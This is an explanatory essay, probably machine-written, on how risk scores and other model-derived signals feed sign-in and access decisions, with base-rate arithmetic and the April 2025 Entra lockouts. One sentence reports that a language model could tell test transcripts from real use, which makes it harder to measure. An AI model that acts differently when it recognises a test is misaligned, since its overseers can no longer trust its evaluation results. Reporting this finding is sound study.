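# Reliability of AI-derived security signals used in access decisions

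## From model output to access decision

Access control is the part of a computer system that determines which people and programs can get in. For a long time it relied on facts the system could check directly, such as whether the password matched, whether the account belonged to the payroll group, or whether the contractor's end date had passed. Over the past decade or so, many systems have also started using the output of a model. The model learns from past activity what is usual and gives each new sign-in a number or a label, such as "risk 0.87" or "abnormal behaviour", which the system then acts on.

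A signal is a piece of information about a user, device, session or action that reaches a system deciding on access. Some signals are recorded facts, such as "this password appears in a leaked file", which someone can check by looking at the file. An AI-derived signal is one that a model inferred from data, such as "this is probably not the account's owner", and it can be wrong even when every record behind it is correct.

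### Authentication and authorization

Authentication establishes who a user is. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) defines it in its *Glossary* as proof that a person holds and controls an authenticator tied to the account. *A Requirement-Based Framework for Engineering Adaptive Authentication* (Hassan, Alnour and colleagues, 2026) sorts authenticators into things a person knows (a password), has (a phone, a security key) or is (a face, a fingerprint). A successful sign-in opens a session, so the user doesn't have to authenticate again for every action.

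Authentication establishes who a person is, and authorization determines what that person may do. A nurse's card and PIN authenticate her to the hospital's system, but she can still lack authorization to open a particular patient's record. AI-derived signals bear on both questions. A warning about a strange login casts doubt on the user's identity, while a warning that an employee is downloading ten times her usual number of files may concern someone who is correctly identified but doing something she shouldn't.

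Such signals are in demand largely because passwords get stolen. Attackers take username and password pairs from one leak and try them automatically on other sites, because people reuse them. A second factor, such as a code on a phone, would make a stolen password much less useful, but few people turn it on. *Pump Up Password Security!* (Wiefling, Jørgensen and colleagues, 2022) cites adoption of 2.5% on Twitter and about 4% on Facebook in 2021. Risk-based authentication is a compromise in which the service asks for stronger proof only when a login looks unusual. Engineers call this request a step-up. In an example from Hassan and colleagues, a fingerprint is enough to open medical records at home, but the same request over a public transport network requires two factors.

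### One sign-in, step by step

Consider a claims handler at an insurance company who signs in at 23:40, with the right password, from a laptop she bought that afternoon.

At first, the service only records observations about the login attempt: the time, the network address, the device, the browser's description of itself, the application the user wants, and the outcome. *Detecting Security Threats from Logon Data* (Ghantasala, Lakkaraju and colleagues, 2026), which describes work at the US bank Wells Fargo, adds the operations that usually follow a login.

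The next step turns the records into features, numbers that describe how this sign-in compares with earlier ones. Ghantasala and colleagues build four groups of them, mostly from the user's previous 14 days: whether a value is new for her, how rare it is, how busy the account has been lately against its own average, and how she compares with colleagues in the same role. They compute rarity as

−log((n + 1) / (N + K)),

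where n counts her earlier sign-ins with that value, N counts all her sign-ins in the period and K is the number of distinct values. If she signed in 40 times, 38 of them from her office desktop, and K is 5, then the desktop has a rarity of 0.14 and the new laptop 3.81.

Any such method is hard to apply to people without a history. Ghantasala and colleagues use the average for the newcomer's role. Okta, an identity company, states in *Risk scoring* that its engine rates every new user's sign-in attempts as "high" until a pattern builds up, so a "high" rating on someone's first day at work reflects a lack of data.

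A model uses the features to compute a score, which is higher for more suspicious cases. Ghantasala and colleagues use an isolation forest, which repeatedly cuts the data at random until each event is isolated. Unusual events need few cuts. The score is 2 raised to the power −h/c, where h is the average number of cuts needed to isolate the event and c is the number needed for a typical event. A typical event scores 0.5, and one that needs half as many cuts scores about 0.71.

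Wiefling and colleagues, who studied logins at the Norwegian telecommunications company Telenor, preferred an older statistical model. For each feature of a login, the model divides the share of all logins with the same value by the share of the user's own logins with that value, then multiplies the results. A browser used in 20% of all logins multiplies the risk score by 20 if it accounts for 1% of the user's own logins, but cuts the score to a quarter if it accounts for 80% of them. A final factor reflects how likely the account is to be a target. The researchers also tried isolation forests and similar methods, but the average Telenor user had only about four logins on record. With so little history, most of these methods rated nearly every login as risky unless all its values matched earlier ones. The same login can therefore score high or low depending on which model the service uses.

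A score affects access only once someone sets a threshold, the value at or above which the system flags a case. A very low threshold makes every login require extra proof of identity, as ordinary two-factor authentication does, while a very high one prompts nobody, including attackers. At Telenor, a threshold that stopped 99.5% of simulated attackers from random places around the world would have made the average user prove their identity again at every second login. With a threshold that stopped fewer than 95% of them, the average user would have had no prompts.

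Ghantasala and colleagues instead base their threshold on how many alerts analysts can review. If analysts can review k alerts a day and the model scores N events in that time, they set the threshold to flag the top k/N of scores. With 50 reviews and 100,000 events, the system flags the top 0.05%. This is a sensible way to manage a team's workload, but it doesn't determine how many of the flagged events are attacks.

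Many products then convert the score into a level (low, medium or high) and look up the action that the organisation's policy prescribes for that level. There are usually three possible actions. *Towards a Risk-Cost Model for Financial Adaptive Authentication* (2026) calls them accept, challenge and reject, and includes a penalty for the friction each challenge causes the user. Suppose the claims handler's login is rated medium and her employer requires a phone code at medium or above. She can continue once she types the code, but if she left her phone at the office, she can't work that night.

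### Decision and enforcement

Two components usually make and enforce an access decision. The policy decision point determines whether a request may go ahead, and the enforcement point carries out the decision by opening, holding or cutting the connection. NIST's *Zero Trust Architecture* (2020) splits the decision point into a policy engine, which makes and logs the decision, and a policy administrator, which sends the commands. "Zero trust" here means that a request is not trusted just because it comes from inside the company network. NIST compares a trusted zone to an airport boarding area, where everyone has passed the security checkpoint and is trusted while they stay there. A zero-trust design makes that zone as small as possible by moving the checkpoints closer to the things they protect.

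*Authorization API 1.0* (Gazitt, Brossard and Tulshibagwale, 2026) standardises how the two components exchange requests and decisions without knowledge of each other's inner workings, so that products from different vendors can work together. A side effect of the split is that an enforcement point can refuse a request without any indication of whether the refusal rests on an expired contract or on a model's inference. The signal may come from another organisation, whose system (the transmitter) can pass it to the receiver in a shared message format such as the Continuous Access Evaluation Profile (CAEP).

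How much an AI-derived signal can do depends on the rule that the policy engine applies, which NIST calls the trust algorithm. A criteria-based algorithm has a list of conditions for each resource and grants access only if the request meets all of them. A score-based algorithm gives each source of information a weight, adds up a confidence level and grants access if the total exceeds a threshold. (This total runs the opposite way from a risk score: more is better.)

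Score-based and criteria-based algorithms can reach different decisions from the same information. Suppose a company gives 40 points for a correct password, 30 for a company-managed device and 30 for behaviour that a model rates as normal, and requires more than 60 points for access. Someone with the password, an unknown laptop and a "normal" rating has 70 points and gets in. A criteria-based algorithm that required all three would refuse. Under the score-based rule, the favourable rating makes up for the lack of a managed device. To prevent this, some designers apply a tighten-only rule, which lets a signal add requirements but never remove one. However, if a criteria-based algorithm includes the model's rating, a single wrong rating shuts out a legitimate employee who meets every other condition.

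NIST also distinguishes singular algorithms, which treat each request alone, from contextual ones, which take the subject's recent history into account. Its example is a personnel officer who normally opens 20 to 30 employee records a day and suddenly opens more than 100. Each request is within the officer's rights, so a singular algorithm may approve all of them, while a contextual one can raise an alert. NIST prefers contextual algorithms where the infrastructure allows them, and this preference creates much of the demand for models of behaviour. It also warns of a "tuning" phase after installation, in which the system refuses requests it should approve and administrators adjust the weights. How long this phase lasts depends partly on how many wrong refusals and approvals the organisation will tolerate.

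### Kinds of AI-derived signal

Login risk, as in the claims handler's case, is probably the most familiar signal. Other signals concern what happens after the login. NIST's *Digital Identity Guidelines* (2025) describe session monitoring, also known as continuous authentication, which looks for signs of fraud in things like typing rhythm, location and the pace of activity. If it finds them, the service should ask for proof of identity again, end the session or alert support staff. Podapati, Nigam and Das (2025) reviewed 41 studies of mobile devices in *A Systematic Review of Context- and Behavior-Aware Adaptive Authentication in Mobile Environments*. They found continuous authentication in about 62% of the studies and machine learning in about 64%, but only a third computed a risk score in real time.

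A face match is also a score, measuring how similar a live image is to a stored one. Websites estimate whether a visitor is a bot, or whether a face looks older than 18. The newest kind of signal is a verdict on an AI agent, a program that carries out tasks on someone's behalf. A second model reads the agent's proposed action and returns something like "allow" or "block".

Microsoft's *Risk-based access policies* describes how the company's identity service, Entra, analyses "hundreds of signals" during each sign-in, condenses them into a sign-in risk level and sends that level to a policy component called Conditional Access. The customer's rules then allow the sign-in, block it, or require a second factor or a fresh login. A high level means that Microsoft is highly confident that someone has compromised the account, while a low level means that anomalies are present but confidence is weaker.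 Some detections are always high because Microsoft has found the leaked password or verified that the network address belongs to an attacker. Unfamiliar sign-in properties can be rated low, medium or high. A rule based only on the level will therefore treat a discovered leak and a strong statistical anomaly alike. Some detections also take up to 48 hours, so they can arrive long after the person has gained access.

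If the user passes the second-factor check, Microsoft closes the risky event and the administrator doesn't need to do anything. This is usually right, since a passed check is good evidence that the sign-in was legitimate, but it isn't proof. In its October 2026 blog post *Identity under attack*, Microsoft lists "MFA fatigue" first among modern attacks. In this attack, the attacker triggers prompts and the user accidentally approves one. In the same post, Microsoft promises investigations up to 90% faster but gives no figures for how many attacks the system catches or how many legitimate users it stops.

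### Right and wrong flags

Every case is either an attack or legitimate, and the system either flags it or does not, so there are four possible outcomes.

| | Flagged | Not flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Attack | True positive | False negative |
| Legitimate | False positive | True negative |

A false positive flags a legitimate user, such as the claims handler without her phone, while a false negative misses a thief whose login looks ordinary. Specialists in biometrics call the first error a false reject and the second a false accept, because their terms describe the decision about the person seeking access rather than the alarm.

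Three proportions summarise the table. The detection rate is the share of attacks that the system flags. Precision is the share of flagged cases that are attacks. Both are calculated from the same true positives but with different denominators, so a system can have a high detection rate and very low precision. The base rate is the share of all cases that are attacks, and it depends on the traffic, not the model.

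The example service is a hypothetical consumer service with 1,000,000 sign-ins a day. In 100 of them, someone with a stolen password is taking over an account, and the rest are legitimate. A model scores each sign-in, and a score at or above the threshold triggers a step-up. This proportion of attacks is plausible. Among 12.5 million successful logins at Telenor over about a year, the company's security team identified 87 account takeovers, so known attacks were rarer there than in the example. Any takeovers the team missed are counted as legitimate logins in the Telenor data, whereas the example assumes that the truth about every sign-in is known.

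A carefully engineered pipeline does not necessarily detect attacks well. Ghantasala and colleagues specified theirs down to the formulas, then tested a reduced version on login records from Los Alamos that include real attacks by a red team (testers acting as intruders). On a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 means that every attack ranks above every legitimate login, their detector scored 0.73, while two simple baseline methods scored 0.76. The researchers do not claim that their framework detects attacks better than existing approaches. If an insurer had installed it untested, the claims handler would have seen the same prompt on her new laptop, and it would have looked just as authoritative. An organisation therefore needs to know how reliable a signal is before it lets access depend on it.

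## Who sent a signal and whether it is true

Suppose the insurance company gets its risk ratings from an outside security firm. At 23:41 the firm's system sends a message that the claims handler's risk level has risen to high, and the insurer's system locks her out. The message can be sound in some respects and faulty in others, so a separate word for each respect is useful.

Authenticity means a message came from the sender it names, and integrity means nobody altered it on the way. A digital signature can establish both. The sender's system computes a number from the exact text of the message and a secret key, and the receiver checks that number with a matching public key. The check fails if an intruder forges a message or changes "low" to "high" in a genuine one, unless the intruder has stolen the secret key.

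A message is accurate if its content is true. This one is false, because the supposed intruder is the claims handler with her new laptop. Its signature is still valid, because the firm's system sent the message.

A message's authority is what the receiver allows it to trigger. The insurer could have logged the warning, asked for a phone code or locked the account. That choice is a matter of the insurer's policy, even when the rating is accurate. A correct warning may not justify a lockout if the user only wants to open the canteen menu.

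NIST's guidance on attributes, the characteristics of users and resources on which access rules depend, makes a similar distinction. *Attribute Considerations for Access Control Systems* (Hu, Ferraiolo and Kuhn, 2019) separates "veracity", which covers whether an attribute is correct and comes from a trustworthy process, from "security", which covers its protection in storage and in transit. It also lists "readiness", which includes how often a system refreshes attributes that change. Frequent refreshing is important for risk ratings because a correct rating can become wrong within hours.

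### Observed and inferred facts

The signals "this certificate has expired" and "this behaviour looks abnormal" can arrive in the same format with the same kind of signature. The first can be wrong if the clock is off or the record is out of date, but an administrator can find the mistake by checking the clock and the record. Checking the second requires finding out who was at the keyboard, which usually happens after the access decision, if at all.

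A receiver can treat the two differently only if it can tell them apart. *Attribute Metadata* (Grassi, Lefkovitz and colleagues, 2018) proposed a way to label them, attaching up to 15 pieces of information to an attribute's value. The five categories of information are provenance (where the value came from), accuracy (who verified it and how), currency (how fresh it is), privacy, and security classification.

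Part of the provenance information is a "pedigree" with four recommended values. A value is authoritative if it came directly from the body responsible for it, sourced if it came from someone else, such as a data broker, and self-asserted if the person supplied it. It is derived if somebody produced it by analysing other data. The researchers' example is a ride-sharing app that works out a customer's home address from pick-up and drop-off points. AI-derived signals belong under this last heading. For two signals about a contractor, the labels might look like this:

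| | "Contract ended on 30 November" | "Behaviour looks abnormal" |
|---|---|---|
| Origin | Personnel department | Security firm |
| Pedigree | Authoritative | Derived |
| Verifier | Origin | Not verified |
| Verification method | Record verification | Not verified |

A signal's pedigree is independent of whether it has been verified. The ride-sharing company could check its inferred address against a utility bill, and the address would then be both derived and verified. A system that infers abnormal behaviour has no comparable record to check against when it has to decide on access.

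The scheme would let a company write a rule such as "never lock an account on a derived, unverified value alone". But it is optional, it covers only individuals, not devices, and it has no field for how often derived values are wrong. Grassi and colleagues suggest that it could one day support a confidence score. They also warn that the labels can disclose too much. If the label on a woman's home address lists her employer as the verifier, the receiver also learns where she works.

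### The CAEP risk event

The message format that many identity products now share carries much less than this. *OpenID Continuous Access Evaluation Profile 1.0* (Cappalli and Tulshibagwale, 2025) defines eight types of messages, called events, that a transmitter can send to a receiver. The OpenID Foundation, a standards body, approved the specification in September 2025 (OpenID Foundation, *Shared Signals Working Group*). Most of the events report something that happened, such as the end of a session or a password change, but the "risk-level-change" event reports an assessment.

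The event has two required fields: the kind of entity at risk (a user or a device, for instance) and the current risk level, which must be LOW, MEDIUM or HIGH. The previous level is optional, and the specification recommends a reason in free text. General fields can add a time, an explanation for administrators and whether a person, a policy or a system triggered the event. There is no field for a probability, an error rate or the model's version. A transmitter could put these details in the free text, but a receiver's software would have no standard way to read them.

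When a transmitter reports a change in the strength of a user's authentication, it must name the scale that the level comes from, such as NIST's. The event for reporting a change in risk level has no such requirement, so one vendor's HIGH may be another's MEDIUM, and the labels come with no stated frequency of attacks. OpenID Foundation's *New events to represent risk level changes* (2024), the proposal that created the event, allows for transmitters sorting numeric ranges into the three levels, but the receiver gets the level without the number or the cut-off points.

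That proposal deliberately leaves the response to the receiver, which may combine ratings from several vendors and weight each differently. This is sensible, because the insurer understands the consequences of a lockout better than the security firm does. However, an insurer that wants to weight vendors by reliability will need evidence from outside the messages.

The specification's sample event shows how little the format constrains the content. In it, a user's risk falls from HIGH to LOW, and the reason given is "PASSWORD_FOUND_IN_DATA_BREACH". A leaked password should raise the risk, and the 2024 proposal lists it as a case for moving to HIGH, but the proposal's sample has the same reversal. Someone may have swapped the two levels. The reason could also refer to the earlier HIGH, with the password since reset, although the specification defines the field as the reason that contributed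 to the change. In June 2025, a reviewer of the draft corrected the spelling of "peripheral" and a missing full stop in this section but did not raise the reversal (OpenID Foundation, *editorial issues in the CAEP spec under public review*, 2025).

The sample is a non-binding illustration. Still, a receiver could verify the signature on such a message, find every field valid, and then relax its checks on a user whose password criminals are sharing.

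The three levels also leave a transmitter with no way to report that the risk is unknown. A developer asked for a fourth value, UNKNOWN, in a proposal circulated on the OpenID Foundation working group's mailing list on 7 May (OpenID Foundation, 2026). The developer disclosed working with Twosense, which monitors users' behaviour throughout a session. When a user goes idle or the monitoring software disconnects, the company has nothing to base a rating on. It can send HIGH, which overstates its confidence and may end a harmless session. It can keep reporting the last known level, which may be stale. Or it can stop sending events, which leaves the receiver unable to distinguish a lost connection from an unchanged risk.

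Under the proposal, UNKNOWN would sit outside the order from LOW to HIGH. Each receiver would decide whether to ignore it, use the last level it received or ask for stronger proof at the next sensitive action. A parallel discussion on the same list, about devices, suggests that one such value may not be enough. A participant objected that "unknown" does not indicate whether the transmitter will have an answer later, whereas a receiver needs to be told when a device has left the company's management and no more updates will come.

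The proposal has no known outcome. It cannot change CAEP 1.0, because the OpenID Foundation's *Public Review Period for Proposed OpenID CAEP Interoperability Profile Final Specification* (2026) states that a final specification is "not subject to further revision", so UNKNOWN would have to be added in a later version. Meanwhile, products are adopting the event as it stands. SailPoint's *Enhancement* announces that the identity company's receiver now accepts the event and automatically matches each one to a person.

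### The Entra lockouts of April 2025

On the morning of Saturday 19 April 2025, an author of a blog for Microsoft 365 administrators could no longer sign in to Teams. Office 365 for IT Pros' *An Account Blocked by MACE Credential Revocation* (2025) reconstructs what happened from the audit log. At 05:01 UTC, a component of Microsoft's Entra had invalidated the account's refresh tokens, the stored credentials that let an app stay signed in without the password. Entra had also added the account to its list of risky users, with "leaked credentials" as the reason, and blocked it.

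Administrators at other organisations reported the same thing. TechRadar's *A Microsoft Entra security update is locking users out of their accounts* (2025) quotes one on Reddit who had about half a dozen blocked users with little in common. All of them used a second factor, and none had a risky sign-in on record. The new alert alone had raised their risk "from zero to high".

According to an explanation from Microsoft that customers passed on, the company discovered on 18 April that its systems had mistakenly been logging some refresh tokens for a small percentage of users, instead of only data about the tokens. Staff invalidated those tokens as a precaution, which accidentally generated alerts that the users' credentials might have leaked. Microsoft had no indication that anyone had gained unauthorised access to the tokens. A spokesperson confirmed to TechRadar that the company had generated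 the alerts inadvertently. The known cause was therefore the token invalidation, not a model's misjudgement.

Microsoft said the alerts occurred between 04:00 and 09:00 UTC on Sunday 20 April, but the blog's log entry is from 05:01 on Saturday 19 April. Since that time falls within the same hours, Microsoft may have given the wrong day, though that is a guess.

In the terms defined above, the alerts were authentic, since they came from Microsoft and there is no suggestion that anyone tampered with them. Their content was false, and better signatures would not have changed that. They had the authority to block people because the customers' systems acted automatically on a high risk level.

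A rule that trusts recorded facts and distrusts inferred ones would not have helped either, because a recorded fact is easier to check than an inference only for someone who has the record. "Leaked credentials" sounds like a recorded fact, and Microsoft rates a discovered leak as high risk for that reason. But the receiver saw only the label, which a maintenance procedure had produced that day.

The usual remedy, a password reset, also hid the error. The blog's author suspected a false positive but reset the password anyway, which cleared the risk and unblocked the account, just as it would have after a true alert. If an analyst later counted every alert that ended in a reset as a successful detection, the lockouts would make the system appear to perform better.

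### Why reliance needs measured performance

The case for demanding evidence about a model's output, beyond a valid signature, can be set out in four steps.

1. A model's output depends on its inputs, its training and the threshold that turns its score into a label.
2. Any of these can be wrong without the output looking different.
3. A valid signature establishes who sent the output and that nobody altered it, and nothing more.
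4. So a receiver that relies on the output needs to know how often such outputs are right in cases like the one at hand.

The claims handler's lockout illustrates the second step. Suppose the firm's model gave her login a score of 0.87. The score may be wrong because an outdated database placed her home network in another country, or because the firm trained the model on office staff who never work at night. Or the score may be reasonable, but an engineer had lowered the threshold for HIGH from 0.90 to 0.85 the week before. In all three cases, the insurer receives the same signed HIGH that it would receive if a thief were using her password.

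This holds for single outputs, but errors sometimes show when many outputs are viewed together. The Entra administrators became suspicious because several unconnected, well-protected users were blocked at once. The claims handler's employer has only one odd lockout from one night, so it lacks that clue.

The third step is slightly too strong, because the sender's identity can be good evidence if the sender has a good record. If tests have shown that a firm's ratings are usually right, the signature shows that those tests apply to this rating. Without authenticity the tests would be useless, since the message might come from anyone. But the signature justifies no more confidence in the rating than the tests do, and none if nobody has tested the firm's ratings.

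The conclusion depends heavily on the phrase "cases like the one at hand". *The Open-Box Fallacy* (Konrad, Adam and colleagues, 2026) argues that institutions should authorise a specific use of a model and never the model in general, mainly because a model can be good at one task and poor at a similar one. It cites a field experiment in which AI improved consultants' work on many tasks, but on one complex managerial task the consultants who used it were 19 percentage points less likely to reach a correct solution.

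They argue that being able to explain a model's inner workings doesn't make it fit for use. They accept that such explanations help to find faults, but they don't think understanding a model is enough to control it. In one clinical study they cite, researchers could detect information about a hazard inside a model 53 percentage points more often than the model's output reflected it.

Konrad and colleagues would require six things of each use: a defined domain, outputs that can be independently checked, monitoring after release, a named accountable party, a way for affected people to appeal, and conditions for withdrawing the system. They treat measured performance as necessary but not sufficient. Each requirement is scored 0 or 1 and the lowest score decides the result, so excellent test results cannot make up for the lack of an appeal. Monitoring is often missing even in medicine, where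 a review they cite found a planned study of performance after release in the documents of only 62 of 692 AI devices approved in the US.

This position paper covers fields such as medicine, credit and criminal justice, and has no data on sign-ins. The all-or-nothing rule also seems too demanding for a signal that at worst makes someone spend ten seconds entering a phone code. But the point about specific uses applies well to sign-ins. A vendor's test of a model on office workers in one country does not establish that the model is reliable for night-shift nurses in another.

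### Three objections

The four steps require a buyer to have grounds for thinking that the process behind a risk rating is reliable. A buyer who has never seen a test result has no such grounds, even if the model happens to be excellent. Some philosophers would say that the argument asks for too much. According to reliabilism, a belief is justified if a reliable process produced it, and the believer doesn't have to check each result. People trust thermometers in this way, and no company could investigate every risk rating before acting on it. Reliabilists are right that checking each result is unnecessary, and the four steps don't require it.

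Reliabilism also faces what philosophers call the generality problem. Any output belongs to many processes at once, and those processes can differ in reliability. Suppose that 5,000 of the example service's million daily sign-ins come from legitimate new users, and the model flags all of them for lack of history, as Okta's engine does. Suppose it also flags 5,000 legitimate sign-ins from established users. Overall, it wrongly flags about 1% of legitimate sign-ins, which sounds reliable, but the rate is about 0.5% for established users and 100% for new users. A support worker helping a locked-out new employee needs the rate for new users.

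Another objection is that people and hand-written rules also make mistakes, and nobody demands published error rates for them. A help-desk worker may reset a password for a thief, and a rule that blocks all foreign sign-ins locks out employees on holiday abroad. The Entra lockouts came from an ordinary procedure. Rejecting a model for errors that the existing method makes more often would be a double standard, so the fair comparison is between the model and whatever the company would use without it. The detector that Ghantasala and colleagues tested did slightly worse than two simple methods, and only testing all three could show this.

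But society doesn't trust human experts unconditionally either. Konrad and colleagues point out that nobody needs a theory of a surgeon's mind to let her operate. She has passed examinations and worked under supervision, she is liable for malpractice, and a formal procedure can withdraw her right to operate. These are ways to measure performance and act on the result. Hand-written rules have a different advantage. An administrator can read "block all foreign sign-ins" and predict who will suffer, but few people can do that with a model that combines hundreds of features. The objection is valid against testing only models, and the better response is to test the people and the rules as well.

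A company can find out whether a new model is better at its own sign-ins only by measuring it there, which is the reply to the last objection, that better models will soon make the worry pointless. Models are improving quickly, and a better one could well lock out fewer claims handlers and miss fewer thieves. Some present complaints will probably look dated in a few years. But measurement may get harder for models that can recognise a test. Konrad and colleagues cite a 2025 experiment in which Gemini 2.5 Pro, a Google language model, distinguished test transcripts from real use with a score of 0.83, where 0.5 is chance and people scored 0.92. This problem applies to language models that judge an agent's actions, but hardly to an isolation forest that scores logins.

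A better model also does not fix faults that arise outside it. It would have received the same outdated network address for the claims handler, and it could not have prevented the Entra alerts, which came from a maintenance procedure.

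## Error rates when attacks are rare

Accuracy, the most familiar measure of a model's performance, is the share of all cases that it classifies correctly. It is a poor guide when almost every case is legitimate. The example service has 100 attacks among 1,000,000 sign-ins a day. A program that never flags anything classifies 999,900 of them correctly, so it is 99.99% accurate but stops no attacks. A model that catches 90 of the attacks and wrongly flags 1% of the legitimate sign-ins is 99.0% accurate, which makes it look worse than the program that flags nothing.

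A vendor may also use "99% accurate" to mean that its model correctly classifies 99% of attacks and 99% of legitimate cases. This is more informative because it gives both error rates, but the insurance company also needs the base rate to work out how many of the people it challenges will be thieves.

### Discrimination and the ROC curve

A detection rate means little without the false-positive rate, the share of legitimate cases that the model flags. Both rates rise as the service lowers the threshold. The receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve plots the detection rate against the false-positive rate for every possible threshold.

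Suppose a model gives three attacks scores of 0.9, 0.7 and 0.4, and four legitimate sign-ins scores of 0.8, 0.3, 0.2 and 0.1. With a threshold of 0.85, it flags one attack and no legitimate sign-ins. At 0.65, it flags two attacks and one legitimate sign-in. At 0.35, it flags all three attacks and still only one legitimate sign-in.

The area under this curve measures discrimination, or how well the score ranks attacks above legitimate cases. If every attack is paired with every legitimate case, the area equals the share of pairs in which the attack has the higher score. In the example, the attack scores higher in 10 of the 12 pairs, so the area is 0.83. The detector that Ghantasala and colleagues tested had an area of 0.73.

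The area under the ROC curve doesn't depend on a threshold or the base rate, which makes it convenient for comparing models. But it averages over the whole curve, including false-positive rates that no service would accept. Two models with the same area can therefore perform very differently at the rates a service would accept.

A hypothetical model scores 90 of the 100 daily attacks above every legitimate sign-in and the other 10 at random. Its area under the ROC curve is 0.90 + 0.10 × 0.5 = 0.95. A second model spreads all 100 attacks evenly among the most suspicious tenth of legitimate sign-ins. On average, an attack then outranks 95% of legitimate sign-ins, so the area is also 0.95. If the service can tolerate 1,000 false alerts a day, the first model catches 90 attacks and the second catches one. A buyer should therefore ask for the detection rate at the false-positive rate it can tolerate.

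### Precision from Bayes' rule

Bayes' rule is the formula that turns these rates into precision. Let D be the detection rate, F the false-positive rate and B the base rate. Out of N cases, N × B are attacks, and the model flags D × N × B of them. The other N × (1 − B) cases are legitimate, and it flags F × N × (1 − B) of those. Dividing the true alerts by all alerts gives the precision, and N cancels out:

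precision = (D × B) / (D × B + F × (1 − B)).

On the example service, B is 0.0001. With a detection rate of 90% and a false-positive rate of 1%, the model produces 90 true alerts and 9,999 false ones a day. Its precision is about 0.9%, so more than 99 of every 100 people it flags are legitimate.

Raising the detection rate would hardly improve precision, since a model that caught all 100 attacks would still have a precision of about 1%. Reducing false positives improves it much more, as the next table shows for a constant detection rate of 90%.

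| False-positive rate | True alerts a day | False alerts a day | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 90 | 9,999 | 0.9% |
| 0.1% | 90 | 1,000 | 8% |
| 0.01% | 90 | 100 | 47% |
| 0.001% | 90 | 10 | 90% |

For half the alerts to be true, false alerts must equal true ones in number. With 90 true alerts, that means 90 false alerts among 999,900 legitimate sign-ins, a false-positive rate of about 0.009%, or one in 11,000.

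A vendor can honestly publish a much higher precision for the same model. If it tests the model on 1,000 attacks and 1,000 legitimate sign-ins, it gets 900 true alerts and 10 false ones, which is a precision of 98.9% by the same formula. The error rates are unchanged, but half of the test cases are attacks instead of one in 10,000, so a precision figure is uninformative without the base rate.

An alert is good evidence even when precision is low, but it isn't enough alone to conclude that a sign-in is an attack. Before the model runs, the chance that a given sign-in is an attack is 1 in 10,000. That chance rises to about 1 in 112 if the model raises an alert and falls to about 1 in 99,000 if it doesn't.

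### Axelsson's argument and the reply

The base-rate fallacy is people's tendency to ignore how rare something is when they interpret a test. Axelsson's *The Base-Rate Fallacy and the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection* (2000) applies this idea to software that searches a computer system's records for break-ins. Its introductory example is a medical test that is right for 99% of sick people and 99% of healthy ones. If 1 person in 10,000 has the disease, someone who tests positive has about a 1% chance of being ill.

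Axelsson's main example is a small office network with a couple of dozen users, which produces 1,000,000 log records a day. Axelsson assumes two intrusions a day that leave ten records each, so the base rate is 2 intrusion records in every 100,000. Even if the software detects every intrusion, its false-positive rate must be 1 in 100,000 for two thirds of its alarms to be true. With a more realistic detection rate of 70% and the same false-positive rate, 58% of alarms are true. At a false-positive rate of 1 in 1,000, at most about 2% of alarms are true.

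Axelsson concluded that the false-positive rate limits how useful such software can be, because the person watching it will stop believing the alarms. The arithmetic is certain, but the claim about people was less so, because Axelsson knew of no experiments on intrusion alarms and relied on studies of operators in places like power stations and paper mills. The numbers also depend on what counts as a case. Axelsson notes that a thief using a stolen identity may leave traces in many more events than the example assumes. A system that judges whole sessions instead of individual records can then work with a higher base rate and more evidence.

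A common view is that the right precision depends on what happens after an alert. *Intrusion-Detection Policies for IT Security Breaches* notes that acting on every alert is costly when attackers are rare, but that ignoring the alerts makes the detector useless. It proposes waiting-time policies, which are rules for responding to signals.

Sign-in systems can handle false alarms more easily because they can respond to an alert with a brief extra check. If the example service answers each of its 10,089 daily alerts with a phone code that takes ten seconds, its legitimate users lose about 28 hours a day in total, an average of a tenth of a second per sign-in. Of every 100 thieves, 90 are asked for a code they probably can't provide. If analysts spent ten minutes on each alert instead, the service would need about 210 of them working full time. If it locked every flagged account, it would shut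 out 111 legitimate users for each thief.

I think this reply is right for most step-ups, though they are harder on some users than others. If one legitimate user in 50 has no phone at hand, like the claims handler, the service locks out about 200 people a day to stop 90 thieves. Frequent prompts also make MFA fatigue attacks more likely to succeed. Whoever sets the threshold should take these harms into account, as the next section discusses.

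### Measured rates for risk-based sign-in

Two studies by overlapping teams measured how often such systems would prompt legitimate users. Wiefling, Dürmuth and Lo Iacono (2021), in *What's in Score for Website Users*, recorded 9,555 logins by 780 medical students on an e-learning website between August 2018 and June 2020. Most of the students lived in the same city, which made them hard to tell apart by location.

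The researchers had no real attacks to test on, so they simulated three kinds of attacker, all with the right password. A naive attacker logs in from a random place in the world with a popular browser. A VPN attacker also knows the victim's country and appears to connect from there. A targeted attacker knows the victim's city and typical browsers too. For each kind, the researchers set the threshold to catch a chosen share of attacks. They then replayed the students' logins in order and counted how often the system would have required more proof of identity.

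For a typical student with 12 logins, the statistical model that the later Telenor study also used gave these results against targeted attackers:

| Targeted attacks caught | Prompts for the typical student |
|---|---|
| 99.92% | Every 2.4 logins |
| 99.47% | Every 6th login |
| 99.00% | Every 12th login |
| Below 97.99% | None |

A prompt at every sixth login is a false-positive rate of roughly 17%, far above the 1% in the invented example. At the example service's base rate, precision would be about 0.06%. Yet the students would have seen far fewer prompts than with ordinary two-factor authentication. This supports the reply to Axelsson well, at least where a prompt is the only consequence.

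A simpler model only checked whether the network address, location and browser had appeared before. Its threshold was much harder to set, because a tiny change cut the share of targeted attacks it caught from 98% to 75%. Wiefling and colleagues found the same weakness at Telenor, where they studied 31.3 million login attempts by 3.3 million users and simulated four kinds of attacker. A tiny change in the simple model's threshold cut protection against VPN attackers from 96% to 53%, while the statistical model lost very little.

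Wiefling and colleagues concluded that prompts at Telenor are rare even when the system catches more than 99% of attacks, except at the strictest settings. How often people log in also made a significant difference. The researchers tried raising the risk scores of accounts with many failed logins, and they advise using such attack data cautiously or not at all.

Both studies count an attack as blocked once the system requires more proof, which assumes that the attacker can't provide it. They are also several years old, and their simulated attackers may differ from today's real ones. Simulation was hard to avoid because even Telenor had only 87 known takeovers. If a model caught 78 of them, its measured detection rate would be 90%, but the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 82% to 94%.

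### Published rates from payments and shops

Few companies publish both precision and detection rates for a system in use. The payments company Stripe published both, at three settings, for its tools that help card issuers decide whether to approve a payment. It has since marked the documentation page with these figures as deprecated.

| Goal of the setting | Precision | Detection rate | Share of payment volume affected |
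|---|---|---|---|
| Prevent fraud | 10–15% | 25–30% | 0.06–0.07% |
| Balance the two | 15–20% | 20–25% | 0.02–0.04% |
| Approve more payments | 25–30% | 10–15% | 0.01–0.02% |

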